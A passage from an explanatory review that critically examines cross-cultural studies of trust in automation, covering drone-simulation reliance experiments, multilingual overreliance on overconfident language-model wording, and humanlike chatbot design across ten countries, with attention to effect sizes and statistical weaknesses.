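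The result also depends on looking only at the first error. Chien reports that across all decisions that followed errors, Turkish and American students overrelied equally often, at 20 percent. The Turkish students underrelied more often, at 12 percent compared with 7 percent in each of the other groups, which is closer to what the theory of honor cultures predicts.

Individual students' stated trust in the target finder only weakly predicted their mistakes. When Chien pooled the three countries, students who trusted the finder more overrelied on it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.14. This doesn't mean that trust protects people from error, because students with the less reliable finder trusted it less and saw more false alarms, which gave them more opportunities to overrely.

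### How the predictions fared

The abstract describes the results as consistent with ten cultural hypotheses. The detailed results are more mixed, as a selection of the hypotheses shows.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Americans will have the most initial trust | Yes |
| Turkish and Taiwanese students will monitor more than Americans | No: the Turkish students checked least, and the other groups were similar |
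| Taiwanese students will keep following the finder after an error | They had the highest rate, at 65%, but the difference could be chance |
| Turkish students will stop using it, or return to it slowly | No: they followed it on 62% of decisions after the first error, against 56% for Americans |
| Taiwanese students' trust will depend most on the automation's purpose | No |
| All groups will follow the finder more when busy | Yes for red and yellow alarms, no for green signals |

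Chien and colleagues interpret some of their results generously. For example, they report partial support for the hypothesis that people in face cultures would trust and rely on automation most if their organization encouraged its use. But the experiment didn't vary encouragement, and the Taiwanese students trusted the target finder about as much as the Americans did.

In 2016, Chien described the checking data as partially confirming the prediction about monitoring, presumably because the Taiwanese students checked often. The theory made predictions for two countries, so results that matched in only one could still be counted as partial support. In 2018, Chien and co-authors wrote that the same data "disconfirm" the prediction.

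### How much difference did country make?

The authors report effect sizes as η² (eta squared). It estimates how much of the variation in a measure goes with one factor, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation linked to the factor}}{\text{variation linked to the factor} + \text{unexplained variation}}$$

The table gives these values as percentages. Those for checking follow from the published test statistics.

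| Measure | Country | Reliability | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with red and yellow alarms | 0.3% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| Rejecting false alarms | 1.7% | 81.9% | 6.2% |
| Correct decisions | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Checks per picture | 2.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

Much of the reliability effect, which makes country look trivial in the first two rows, comes from the experiment's design. A student with perfect eyesight who ignored the target finder completely would still agree with 80 percent of the reliable finder's red and yellow alarms, because 80 percent of them mark real targets. The same student would agree with 80 percent of the unreliable finder's red alarms but only 20 percent of its yellow ones. If the two colors are equally common, overall agreement falls from 80 to 50 percent, regardless of the student's opinion of the finder.

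The measure of rejecting false alarms has the same problem, since the unreliable finder gives students many more false alarms to reject. Some very large workload effects may also come from the material. Students caught more targets that the green signal had missed in the fast session, and workload accounted for 83 percent of the variation. That would be a surprisingly large effect of time pressure, but it is easy to explain if the fast session contained more missed targets.

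Checking is a better test because students could check any picture they liked. Country accounted for more of the variation in checking than reliability or workload did, but only 2.3 percent, so a student's country was a poor predictor of how often that student checked. Country accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in initial trust.

Even these modest differences are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The tests of behavior appear to treat each student's two sessions as independent, giving 720 observations from 360 people. But a student who rarely checks in one session will probably rarely check in the other, so counting the sessions separately overstates the evidence for a difference between countries.

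### The same students and an unexplained detour

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) studied the students' other job, preventing collisions, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They asked whether people rely more on automation when they can see the reason for its suggestions, and whether this depends on culture. They also varied the degree of automation, or how much of the job the machine took over.

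In each country, the students were split into four groups of 30. One group had no help with navigation. A second saw a red square wherever two drones were about to come too close, but had to reroute them by hand. A third had a replanner, which offered to change a drone's path without showing the conflict or the new route in advance. Students could accept by clicking a button. The fourth had both the red squares and the replanner. The warnings were right 90 percent of the time, and the detours always worked.

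When students couldn't see the reason for a detour, the Taiwanese accepted an average of 11.25 proposals, the Americans 6.62 and the Turkish 4.32. Highlighting the problem tripled the Turkish average to 12.95 and doubled the American average to 13.40, while the Taiwanese average rose to 14.67. The countries then no longer differed reliably.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues interpret the Taiwanese result as automation bias. In their view, people in a face culture accept a recommendation they don't understand because it comes from an authority. But accepting these proposals was a good strategy. It would have eliminated collision damage while adding a few unnecessary detours, and students could see on the screen how well earlier detours had worked. The Taiwanese students may have noticed that the replanner was reliable. "Automation bias" also fits poorly because the students rarely had any contradictory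 evidence to ignore.

There is also no direct evidence that the Taiwanese students saw the replanner as an authority. They scored highest of the three groups on acceptance of unequal power on Chien and colleagues' questionnaire, but their average was only 1.96 on a five-point scale, so they too mostly rejected it.

The Turkish students' reluctance to use the unexplained replanner was underreliance, but in the same sessions, as a group, they overrelied on the target finder more than the others did. A designer who knew only that Turkish users were distrustful couldn't have predicted whether they would rely on a given aid too little or too much.

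Stated trust also predicted behavior in one task but not the other. Among Turkish students, its correlation with following the target finder was a negligible 0.06, but its correlation with accepting unexplained detours was 0.44. The correlation for detours was 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan. Chien and colleagues suggest that people rely on trust when they can't see what a machine is reacting to. This is plausible, and in the pooled data the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.09 when students could see the conflict. The evidence for a difference between countries is weaker, because each of those three correlations comes from only 30 students, and the difference between 0.17 and 0.44 could easily be chance.

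The paper's practical advice goes well beyond this evidence. It suggests that introducing driverless cars without steering wheels might be unwise in honor cultures. A safer lesson is to show people the reasons for the action a system proposes, since that raised acceptance in all three countries, and raised it most in the group that had been most reluctant.

### Skill, experience and three universities

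The best evidence for an explanation other than culture comes from the students who had no help with navigation, and so had no replanner or highlighting to trust or distrust. The Turkish students in this group still let their drones come too close more often, with an average damage score of 22.1, compared with 16.3 for the Americans and 16.4 for the Taiwanese. They seem to have found the simulation harder. With both aids, the Turkish, American and Taiwanese scores fell to 10.4, 9.4 and 8.9 respectively, and the difference between countries was no longer reliable.

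Greater difficulty could also explain the results with the target finder. A student struggling to keep five drones apart has less time to wait three seconds for a sharper picture, and will make more mistakes in both directions when deciding from a blurry one. The Turkish students may have checked less because they were busier, regardless of what their culture had taught them about betrayal. The experiment can't confirm this, since the unaided students were also using the target finder, and attending to one task could have hurt their performance on the other.

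Computer experience may be one source of the difference in skill. The Turkish students used a computer for an average of 17.7 hours a week, the Americans for 25.3 and the Taiwanese for 30.5. The Turkish students also checked pictures and accepted unexplained detours the least and the Taiwanese the most, with the Americans in between. Three groups are too few to establish a link, but computer experience fits these two results at least as well as honor and face do.

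The American students studied information science, while the Taiwanese and Turkish students studied business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the student populations may have differed in ways unrelated to national culture. Women made up 79 percent of the Turkish sample and 67 percent of each of the other two.

Comparing students with similar computer experience, or first measuring everyone's accuracy without a target finder, would help separate skill from reliance. The researchers also had no validated way to measure how far each student endorsed the values of a dignity, face or honor culture, so they assigned the labels by country. The experiment can therefore show that the three groups behaved differently, but not that honor or face was the reason.

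### Replication and AI assistants

The 2018 and 2020 papers analyze the same 360 students, so the later one is not a replication. *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), a conference paper that reports the trust ratings, also uses this sample. All three publications report lower trust among the Turkish students, but their agreement is not evidence that new students would give the same answers.

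More recent experiments have tested how people in different countries respond to language-model assistants, but with different tasks. Users rarely learn afterwards whether an assistant's answer was right, and checking a medical or legal claim takes much longer than three seconds. An assistant's output can also change with the user's language, whereas the drone software's alarms were equally reliable in every country. A closer extension of the drone study would first measure how well new participants in the same three countries did the task alone, then give them an assistant with a known error rate and a quick way to check its answers.

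## How speakers of four languages read an AI's expressions of confidence

The drone software showed every student the same colored alarms, but a chatbot usually signals doubt in words, which change with the user's language. Linguists call these words and phrases epistemic markers. Strengtheners such as "definitely" signal certainty, and weakeners, or hedges, such as "maybe" signal doubt. The woman with the fever might look for the leaflet if the assistant wrote "perhaps 600 mg", but take the tablets at once if it wrote "certainly 600 mg".

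An assistant's confidence markers protect a user only if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong and the user takes the hedge seriously. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both conditions in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They counted the markers models produced in five languages, then tested how bilingual people responded to them in four.

### What the models wrote

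The researchers gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used parallel versions of each question in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt opened with ten worked examples, five with a confident comment such as "It's definitely D" and five with a doubtful one such as "It might be B". The models then had to answer a new question and comment in the same style.

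Three raters per language scored how certain GPT-4o's expressions of confidence sounded, from 1 to 7. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 and 7 as strong. In Japanese, 59 percent of the expressions were weak, compared with 4 percent in English. Strong expressions made up 42 percent of the total in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin. Linguists have reported a broadly similar pattern in people, who tend to hedge more in Japanese and use more strong expressions in German and Mandarin.

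When GPT-4o expressed confidence with a strengthener, its answer was wrong 11 percent of the time in English, about 15 or 16 percent in French, German and Japanese, and 18 percent in Mandarin. Part of the difference is that the model was less accurate overall in the other languages. Across all questions, it was wrong 19 percent of the time in English and 23 percent in Japanese. In both languages, the error rate for answers with a strengthener was about eight points below the overall rate, so strengtheners were of some use in judging whether an answer was right. The smaller Llama's strengtheners were of almost no use for this in Japanese, where it got 69 percent of all questions wrong and 70 percent of those it answered with a strengthener.

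### What bilingual readers did

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 English speakers who also spoke French, 45 who also spoke German, and 45 who also spoke Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced so few weakeners in it. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They could use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had designed the task in *Relying on the Unreliable* so that people would have little besides the wording to judge by.

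Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. In each set, five of the AI's answers began with a strengthener, five with a weakener, 15 with a moderate marker and five with a plain phrase like "The answer is".

Participants relied on 66 percent of the strengthened answers in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on answers with moderate markers and weakeners in Japanese than they did in English. The French and German speakers treated moderate markers and weakeners about the same in both languages.

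The extra hedging in Japanese did not protect people as one might expect. A hedge helps only if it prompts the reader to check, and Japanese speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese as if the hedge were not there. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers adjust to what is normal in a language. If most answers include "I think", readers can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check.

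The Japanese speakers might instead have been more willing to rely on AI in general when they worked in Japanese. We would then expect them to rely more on plain answers too, but the paper reports an increase only for answers with a marker, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### Calculating overreliance risk

The researchers combine the two experiments in one measure. It estimates how often someone who reads a strengthened answer will rely on it when it is wrong:

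$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strengthener}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

For GPT-4o in English and Japanese, this gives:

$$\text{English: } 66.34\% \times 11.26\% = 7.47\%$$

$$\text{Japanese: } 78.91\% \times 14.85\% = 11.72\%$$

Readers would wrongly rely on about seven of every 100 strengthened answers in English and twelve in Japanese. The table gives GPT-4o's results for all five languages.

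| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that produced a marker | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
| Strengthened answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% | 18% |
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% | Not tested |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% | Unknown |

The model's errors account for more of the gap in risk between English and Japanese than readers' reliance does. Answers with strengtheners were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese as in English, and people relied on them 1.19 times as often. If people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as much as on English ones, the risk in Japanese would still have been 9.9 percent. In French, people relied on strengtheners less than in English, but the risk was higher because the model made more mistakes.

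### How often each marker occurs

The measure starts from an answer that already contains a strengthener, so it leaves out how often users see one. GPT-4o hedged in most of its marked Japanese answers, and the figure of 11.72 percent doesn't apply to those. A fuller measure would add up the risk from every kind of marker, *m*, including no marker at all:

$$\text{risk per answer} = \sum_{m} P(m) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid m) \times P(\text{rely} \mid m)$$

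The paper gives figures for the last two terms only for strengtheners. It states some marker shares in the text and shows the other shares, the error rates and the reliance rates in bar charts. It gives no separate error rate for answers without a marker because the researchers removed those answers.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how often strengtheners lead to overreliance. In English, strengtheners make up 42 percent of markers and carry a 7.47 percent risk of overreliance, so they lead to about 3.1 cases per 100 marked answers. In Japanese, weakeners make up 59 percent of markers, so strengtheners can make up at most 41 percent and lead to at most 4.8 cases per 100. If strengtheners make up less than 27 percent of Japanese markers, they lead to fewer cases than in English.

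The hedged answers could easily reverse that advantage. Suppose a quarter of GPT-4o's hedged Japanese answers were wrong, which is close to its overall error rate. If readers relied on 20 percent of hedged answers, weakeners would add about three cases per 100. At 40 percent, they would add about six, more than strengtheners could possibly add. Whether Japanese users face a higher risk overall depends heavily on how often they rely on hedged answers, which the headline measure does not include.

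Mandarin may be the most serious gap in the data. Suppose Mandarin speakers relied on strengtheners at a rate between the French 55 percent and the Japanese 79 percent. With strengtheners making up 80 percent of markers, and 18 percent of the answers containing them wrong, strengtheners would lead to 8 to 11 cases of overreliance per 100 marked answers, at least two and a half times the English figure.

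Answers without any confidence marker may matter more than answers with one. GPT-4o produced a marker for only 29 percent of the English prompts, even though every prompt included ten examples of how to use them. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found markers in only 5 percent of answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. Their American participants relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones. The bilingual participants in the later study relied on plain answers even more than on strengthened ones. Even people who take hedges seriously won't be protected in ordinary use if an assistant hedges only when a researcher asks it to.

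### Errors and reliance come from different questions

The error rates come from exam questions in dozens of subjects, but the reliance rates come from geography trivia. A biologist might spot a wrong answer about cell membranes however confident it sounded. Participants in the reliance task couldn't do this because they saw only the opening words, never the answer. The experiment measured how willing they were to rely on an AI, but it couldn't measure overreliance directly because they had no wrong answer to act on.

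Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on confident wrong answers as often as on confident right ones. The assumption is reasonable when users know nothing about the subject, but when they know something, the result probably overstates the risk.

People may also learn how well a particular assistant's markers reflect its accuracy. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' task, Americans saw complete answers over 50 rounds and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. When the markers matched the AI's accuracy, participants soon relied on 99 percent of strengthened answers and about 1 percent of hedged ones. The habits people bring from their own language might therefore change as they get feedback on an assistant's answers.

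Early overconfidence had a lasting effect, however. In one group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its confidence markers were reliable in the remaining 30, but participants chose well in only 86 percent of those rounds. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers chose well in 98 percent. Users of real assistants seldom get feedback this quickly, so they would probably learn more slowly.

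### Does "I think" mean the same in Japanese?

The label "weakener" covers phrases of different strength in different languages. GPT-4o's most common Japanese weakeners include *X da to omou* ("I think it's X") and *X ga tadashii to omou* ("I think X is correct"), but the French and German equivalents, "Je pense que c'est X" and "Ich denke, dass es X ist", count as moderate. The most common English weakeners are more tentative phrases such as "It could be X" and "It might be X".

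If the study had counted *omou* phrases as moderate, weakeners would have made up much less than 59 percent of the Japanese markers. And if the reliance task used phrases like these, the Japanese speakers may have relied on weakeners more in Japanese because the Japanese weakeners expressed less doubt.

The Japanese raters scored these phrases as weak, but the researchers had picked raters whose scores on a trial set agreed best with their own, so the ratings are not fully independent evidence. People may also hear *omou* as uncertain and rely on the answer anyway.

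The linguistic evidence makes that plausible. *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse* (Lauwereyns, 2000) analyzed conversations between 20 pairs of Japanese speakers, who used hedges, including *omou*, when they lacked knowledge, but also to soften a statement, protect themselves or show solidarity. Someone used to hearing *omou* as a courtesy has little reason to take it as a sign of uncertainty. That explanation assumes that people read a machine's sentences as they would a person's.

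Japanese speakers also differ among themselves. Lauwereyns found that younger speakers hedged more than older ones and women more than men, and that older speakers tended to regard such hedges as corrupt or inappropriate. The counts include conversational fillers such as *nanka* ("like"), which an assistant would rarely write, so the size of these differences may not carry over to chatbots. But an older and a younger Japanese user could read the same hedge differently.

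A correct translation can also change the probability that readers infer. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked British and Chinese people to estimate the probabilities meant by seven phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The median Chinese estimate was 50 percent for "likely" and 70 percent for "very likely", far below what the panel intended. University students and people the researchers approached in a park gave these same medians. Only 6 percent of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in the panel's order, compared with 37 percent of the British students.

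One difference came from a mistranslation. The Chinese edition of the panel's report translated "unlikely" as a phrase that means "impossible", and about half of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Anyone comparing how two cultures read "unlikely" could have mistaken this for a cultural difference.

### What a bilingual experiment can show

Comparing each person's responses in two languages removes much of what made the drone results hard to interpret. A participant who rarely used computers or disliked AI brought the same experience and attitude to both languages. The researchers also varied which language came first, so practice didn't favor either one. If the same person relies more on an AI in Japanese than in English, the cause must be the language or something that changes with it, which could include the particular phrases, the machine translation of the questions,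 or whether the person is reading in a first or second language.

The French and German speakers also switched languages, but they didn't become generally more willing to rely on marked answers. If most participants in all three groups had learned English as a second language, reading in one's first language can't fully explain the Japanese result.

The overreliance calculation loses part of this advantage because its English reliance rate of 66.34 percent is an average over all three groups, and two-thirds of those people spoke French or German. The direct comparison of the same Japanese speakers in both languages is better evidence that language matters.

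Even that comparison is small. The Japanese figure of 78.91 percent is based on about 225 choices by 45 people, who each saw five strengthened answers. Each language had only five strengthened phrases, so one unusually persuasive phrase could have shifted the average by several points.

The results may not apply to people who speak only Japanese. Bilinguals know how English speakers hedge, and they can check an answer against English sources. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how people use imperfect machine translations, found that bilingual and non-bilingual users relied on them differently. Non-bilingual users relied too much on translations even when they weren't confident in them, mainly because they had no way to evaluate them. Monolingual chatbot users might likewise rely on an answer because they have fewer ways to check it, however they interpret the hedges.

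The experiment provides even less evidence about national culture. A person's acceptance of unequal power, for example, presumably doesn't change much between sets of trivia questions, so it can't easily explain why the same person relied more on the AI in Japanese. Researchers could study culture by holding the language constant and varying the country, for example by giving the same French answers to people in France, Quebec and Senegal.

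### Newer models and more languages

The models in this study are now more than two years old. In the closest follow-up, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages, the original five plus Hindi and Italian, to judge confidence phrases written by GPT-5 mini. For each phrase, raters gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its own answer. They didn't choose whether to rely on the answer, so the follow-up measured how confident the AI sounded rather than what people would do.

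Raters gave high-certainty phrases lower probabilities in Japanese than in any of the other six languages, although people in the earlier experiment relied most on strengtheners in Japanese. Both results could be right, since a reader may think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still use its answer. But together they make it harder to argue that Japanese strengtheners persuade people by sounding especially certain in a language full of hedges.

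The Japanese raters also disagreed about double hedges, such as a phrase meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some put the AI's confidence near zero, while others put it at low to moderate. Italian and Hindi raters gave relatively high probabilities to phrases meant to convey very little confidence. This is consistent with their discounting hedges, though only a reliance experiment could confirm that they do.

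These comparisons rest on seven to ten raters per language. GPT-5 mini also wrote different phrases in each language, so the Japanese high-certainty phrases may have been milder. Terranova and colleagues excluded raters who gave surprisingly low values to confident phrases or high values to doubtful ones. This removed three of the ten Hindi raters, two of the ten Chinese and one of the ten Japanese, but none in the four European languages. Some of the excluded raters may have been careless, but others may have read the phrases differently, and the study was meant to detect such differences.

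Newer models still don't use uncertainty markers consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how often the answers contradicted one another. They then calculated the average internal confidence for each marker.

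Within one set of questions, GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its actual confidence by about 11 percentage points. The difference grew to 26 points when the researchers applied an average from one set to another. A user who had worked out what the model meant by "probably" in history could therefore be misled by the same word in medicine. The study didn't compare languages, but its results suggest that tuning confidence wording by language would be difficult, because a phrase may not have a stable meaning to translate.

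In languages with less training data, a model's stated confidence may be almost useless, however readers interpret it. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested small and medium-sized open models on exam questions in 16 African languages and English. In one test, seven models stated their confidence as a percentage. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence 71 percent of the time in English but only 54 percent in the African languages, where guessing would give 50 percent. Hedges based on such confidence scores would do little to help readers decide which answers to check. The study involved no human participants, so it doesn't show how speakers of these languages would respond.

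Grimbly also shows how hard it is to separate a model's use of confidence from its knowledge. The gap nearly disappeared when Grimbly limited the English questions to ones hard enough to lower English accuracy to the level of the African languages. Most of the gap remained when it matched questions by their difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages.

The same problem affects the error rates in the overreliance measure. GPT-4o's Japanese strengtheners may have been wrong more often because the questions were harder for it in Japanese, even if it was no more prone to overstate its confidence. But differences in knowledge are probably not the whole explanation, because Terranova and colleagues compared 23 open models and found that calibration still differed by language after they adjusted for accuracy.

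## Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

An assistant's wording can also affect how human it seems. The woman with the fever gets the same dose from "Oh no, poor you! I'd go for 600 mg" as from "Recommended dose: 600 mg", but the first sounds more like a friend. Many researchers worry that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to a machine, will make people trust AI too much. If they are right, and people in some cultures anthropomorphize more readily, humanlike design would be riskier in some countries than in others.

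*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of humanlike chatbot design with 3,500 people, both using GPT-4o. Three of the four authors work at Google, which makes its own chatbots, and the fourth did the research there.

### How human GPT-4o seemed

The first study recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. They chatted with GPT-4o for four to five minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to have a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on ten attributes, including how humanlike it seemed, on a five-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike".

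About 68 percent of participants placed the chatbot on the humanlike side of the scale, and 75 percent rated it as conscious. But fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (22 percent). The percentages for these explanations are rough because an AI model sorted the answers into categories, and even two human raters often disagreed on how to sort them.

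The average humanlikeness rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries into these two clusters after seeing each country's average, which guaranteed some gap. But if the countries did not really differ, grouping them this way would typically produce a gap of only about 0.2 points from chance differences between samples this small, so most of the 0.69-point gap probably reflects a real difference in how people answered. Based on the published averages and spreads, a person's cluster accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in ratings.

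Language alone can't explain the gap, because the Nigerians and Americans both chatted in English but fell into different clusters. Courtesy might explain some of it, since "humanlike" can sound like a compliment and people in some countries may be more inclined to give one. Gender and previous use of AI made no detectable difference. Ratings rose with age until around 50 and then fell.

To test whether culture was the reason, the researchers used a measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. People in culturally more distant countries tended to find the chatbot more humanlike (correlation 0.52), but with only ten countries, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.87, so there may be a strong relationship or none.

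### Four versions of one chatbot

In the second study, the researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions.

| | Factual conversation | Sociable conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Machinelike design** | Robot emoji, fast and uniform replies, neutral and task-focused | Robot emoji, fast and uniform replies, but warm, empathetic and curious about the user |
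| **Humanlike design** | Human emoji, a name such as Alex, casual style, replies of varying speed and length, but task-focused | Human emoji, name and casual style, and also warm, empathetic and curious about the user |

Humanlike design alone raised the humanlikeness rating by 0.20 points over the version with machinelike design and conversation, and sociable conversation alone raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so their effects seem to be independent.

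The most humanlike version had a statistically significant effect on anthropomorphism in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. According to the abstract, however, humanlike design increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries". The nonsignificant results don't show that the design had no effect in those three countries. If the true effect were 0.39 points everywhere, a comparison of 100 people with another 100 would detect it only about 60 percent of the time. We would then expect significant results in three or four of the six countries, close to the three observed.

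### Trusting a chatbot with money

The researchers measured trust with questions and with a trust game, a standard tool in experimental economics. Each participant received 100 points, which they could exchange for real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A participant who sent *x* points and got *y* back finished with:

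$$\text{payoff} = 100 - x + y$$

Someone who sends 50 of her 100 points gives the chatbot 150, because the points she sends are tripled. If it returns 75, she finishes with 125, but if it returns nothing, she has only 50. She comes out ahead only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives.

Across the six countries, people sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. With about 1,200 people in this comparison, a true difference of more than about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Participants didn't reliably report more trust when asked directly, either.

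This is good evidence that a more human style didn't make people more willing to bet on the chatbot's generosity, but weaker evidence about whether they would follow its advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximize its own points. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to send nothing, even if they thought the chatbot was always right about cooking. In Lee and See's terms, the game tests trust in the machine's purpose, whereas someone asking about a dose also needs to judge its performance.

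People did write longer messages to the most humanlike version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper treats this as greater engagement, but it also suggests that people may simply have matched the length of the humanlike chatbot's longer messages.

### Does seeming human lead to trust?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because the humanlike versions didn't seem more competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Across more than 2,000 interactions, a language model's perceived competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed to them. A chatbot could therefore seem more human without seeming more competent, which is what earns trust.

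Kadambi and colleagues also found that warmth and cognitive empathy, or understanding what the other person thinks, predicted both anthropomorphism and trust. In the six-country experiment, participants rated the most humanlike chatbot higher for warmth and empathy, but their trust stayed the same. The increase may have been too small to affect trust. Or people who already like chatbots may rate them as both warm and trustworthy, in which case making a chatbot warmer wouldn't necessarily make anyone trust it more.

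*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on adopting chatbots, reports that anthropomorphism is more strongly related to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and that the relationship weakens as individualism rises. These associations don't establish that giving a chatbot a human name would raise trust in Eastern countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, for example, found that people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, even though the humanlike design didn't raise trust overall.

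Users' reliance on a chatbot can change without any change in how human it seems to them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities, such as intentions, to the models. The machine video did not, but in a second experiment with 604 people, it made viewers less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A plain explanation of how a chatbot works may therefore help protect users even if the chatbot seems just as human to them.

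### The claim that Brazil and Japan differ

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture, and they call for AI rules that reflect this. Their main evidence is a contrast between Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more engaged during the chat and more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a potential friend and report trusting it. In Japan, people were less inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend or trust it, but only when the chatbot combined humanlike design with factual conversation.

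These analyses were exploratory, and there were a lot of them. Six countries, three humanlike versions to compare with the machinelike one, and six outcomes give:

$$6 \times 3 \times 6 = 108 \text{ estimates}, \qquad 108 \times 0.05 = 5.4$$

Even if humanlike design had no effect on anyone, about five estimates would reach p < 0.05 by chance, some positive and some negative. The discussion highlights four positive effects in Brazil and three negative ones in Japan. These seven are examples rather than a full count, but they are not many more than the five expected by chance.

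Many of the results are in two countries and point in the same direction within each. This could still be due to chance, because the estimates aren't independent. Someone who trusts a chatbot will probably also want to use it again, and all three comparisons within a country use the same control group of about 100 people. If the Japanese control group happened to include more chatbot enthusiasts than usual, several outcomes would appear to fall at once.

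A positive result in Brazil and a negative one in Japan also don't by themselves establish that the two countries differ. The researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects directly, and this requires many more people because both effects are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of Δ standard deviations, a study would need about this many people per condition in each country:

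$$n \approx 4 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With 100 people per condition, the smallest difference a study could detect this reliably is 0.56 standard deviations. That is much larger than the effect of humanlike design on perceived humanlikeness itself, which was about 0.32. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 800 people per condition in each country.

### What a confirmatory test would need

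A confirmatory study would recruit new participants and test one or two predictions specified in advance, such as that humanlike design with factual conversation lowers trust in Japan and raises it in Brazil. The researchers wrote an analysis plan for their second study, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected the data. They followed the plan and labeled departures from it as exploratory.

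A new study should also report how many people it excludes in each country. The six-country experiment dropped about 1,200 people, a third of otherwise eligible participants, for failing attention checks or other quality standards. If careless answers were more common in some countries, the remaining samples could differ in ways that have little to do with culture.

Most importantly, the experiment couldn't measure overreliance, because small talk about food may give users no wrong answers to accept. People may respond differently to a friendly tone when they are deciding how much medicine to take or where to put their savings. A better experiment would have the assistant give both right and wrong answers to questions that matter, then check whether a more human style makes people accept more of the wrong ones.

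The range of designs was also limited. All four versions used GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the "machinelike" chatbot may have seemed fairly human. The researchers had planned to include China, but OpenAI's model wasn't accessible there.

### Are Japanese people unusually open to machines?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' Japanese participants were in the cluster that found GPT-4o less humanlike, even though the paper lists animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, as a reason to expect more anthropomorphism in Japan. People who expect this often argue that Shinto and Buddhist traditions make Japanese people more willing to see a machine as something like a person, and that heroic robots in popular culture, such as Astro Boy, contribute.

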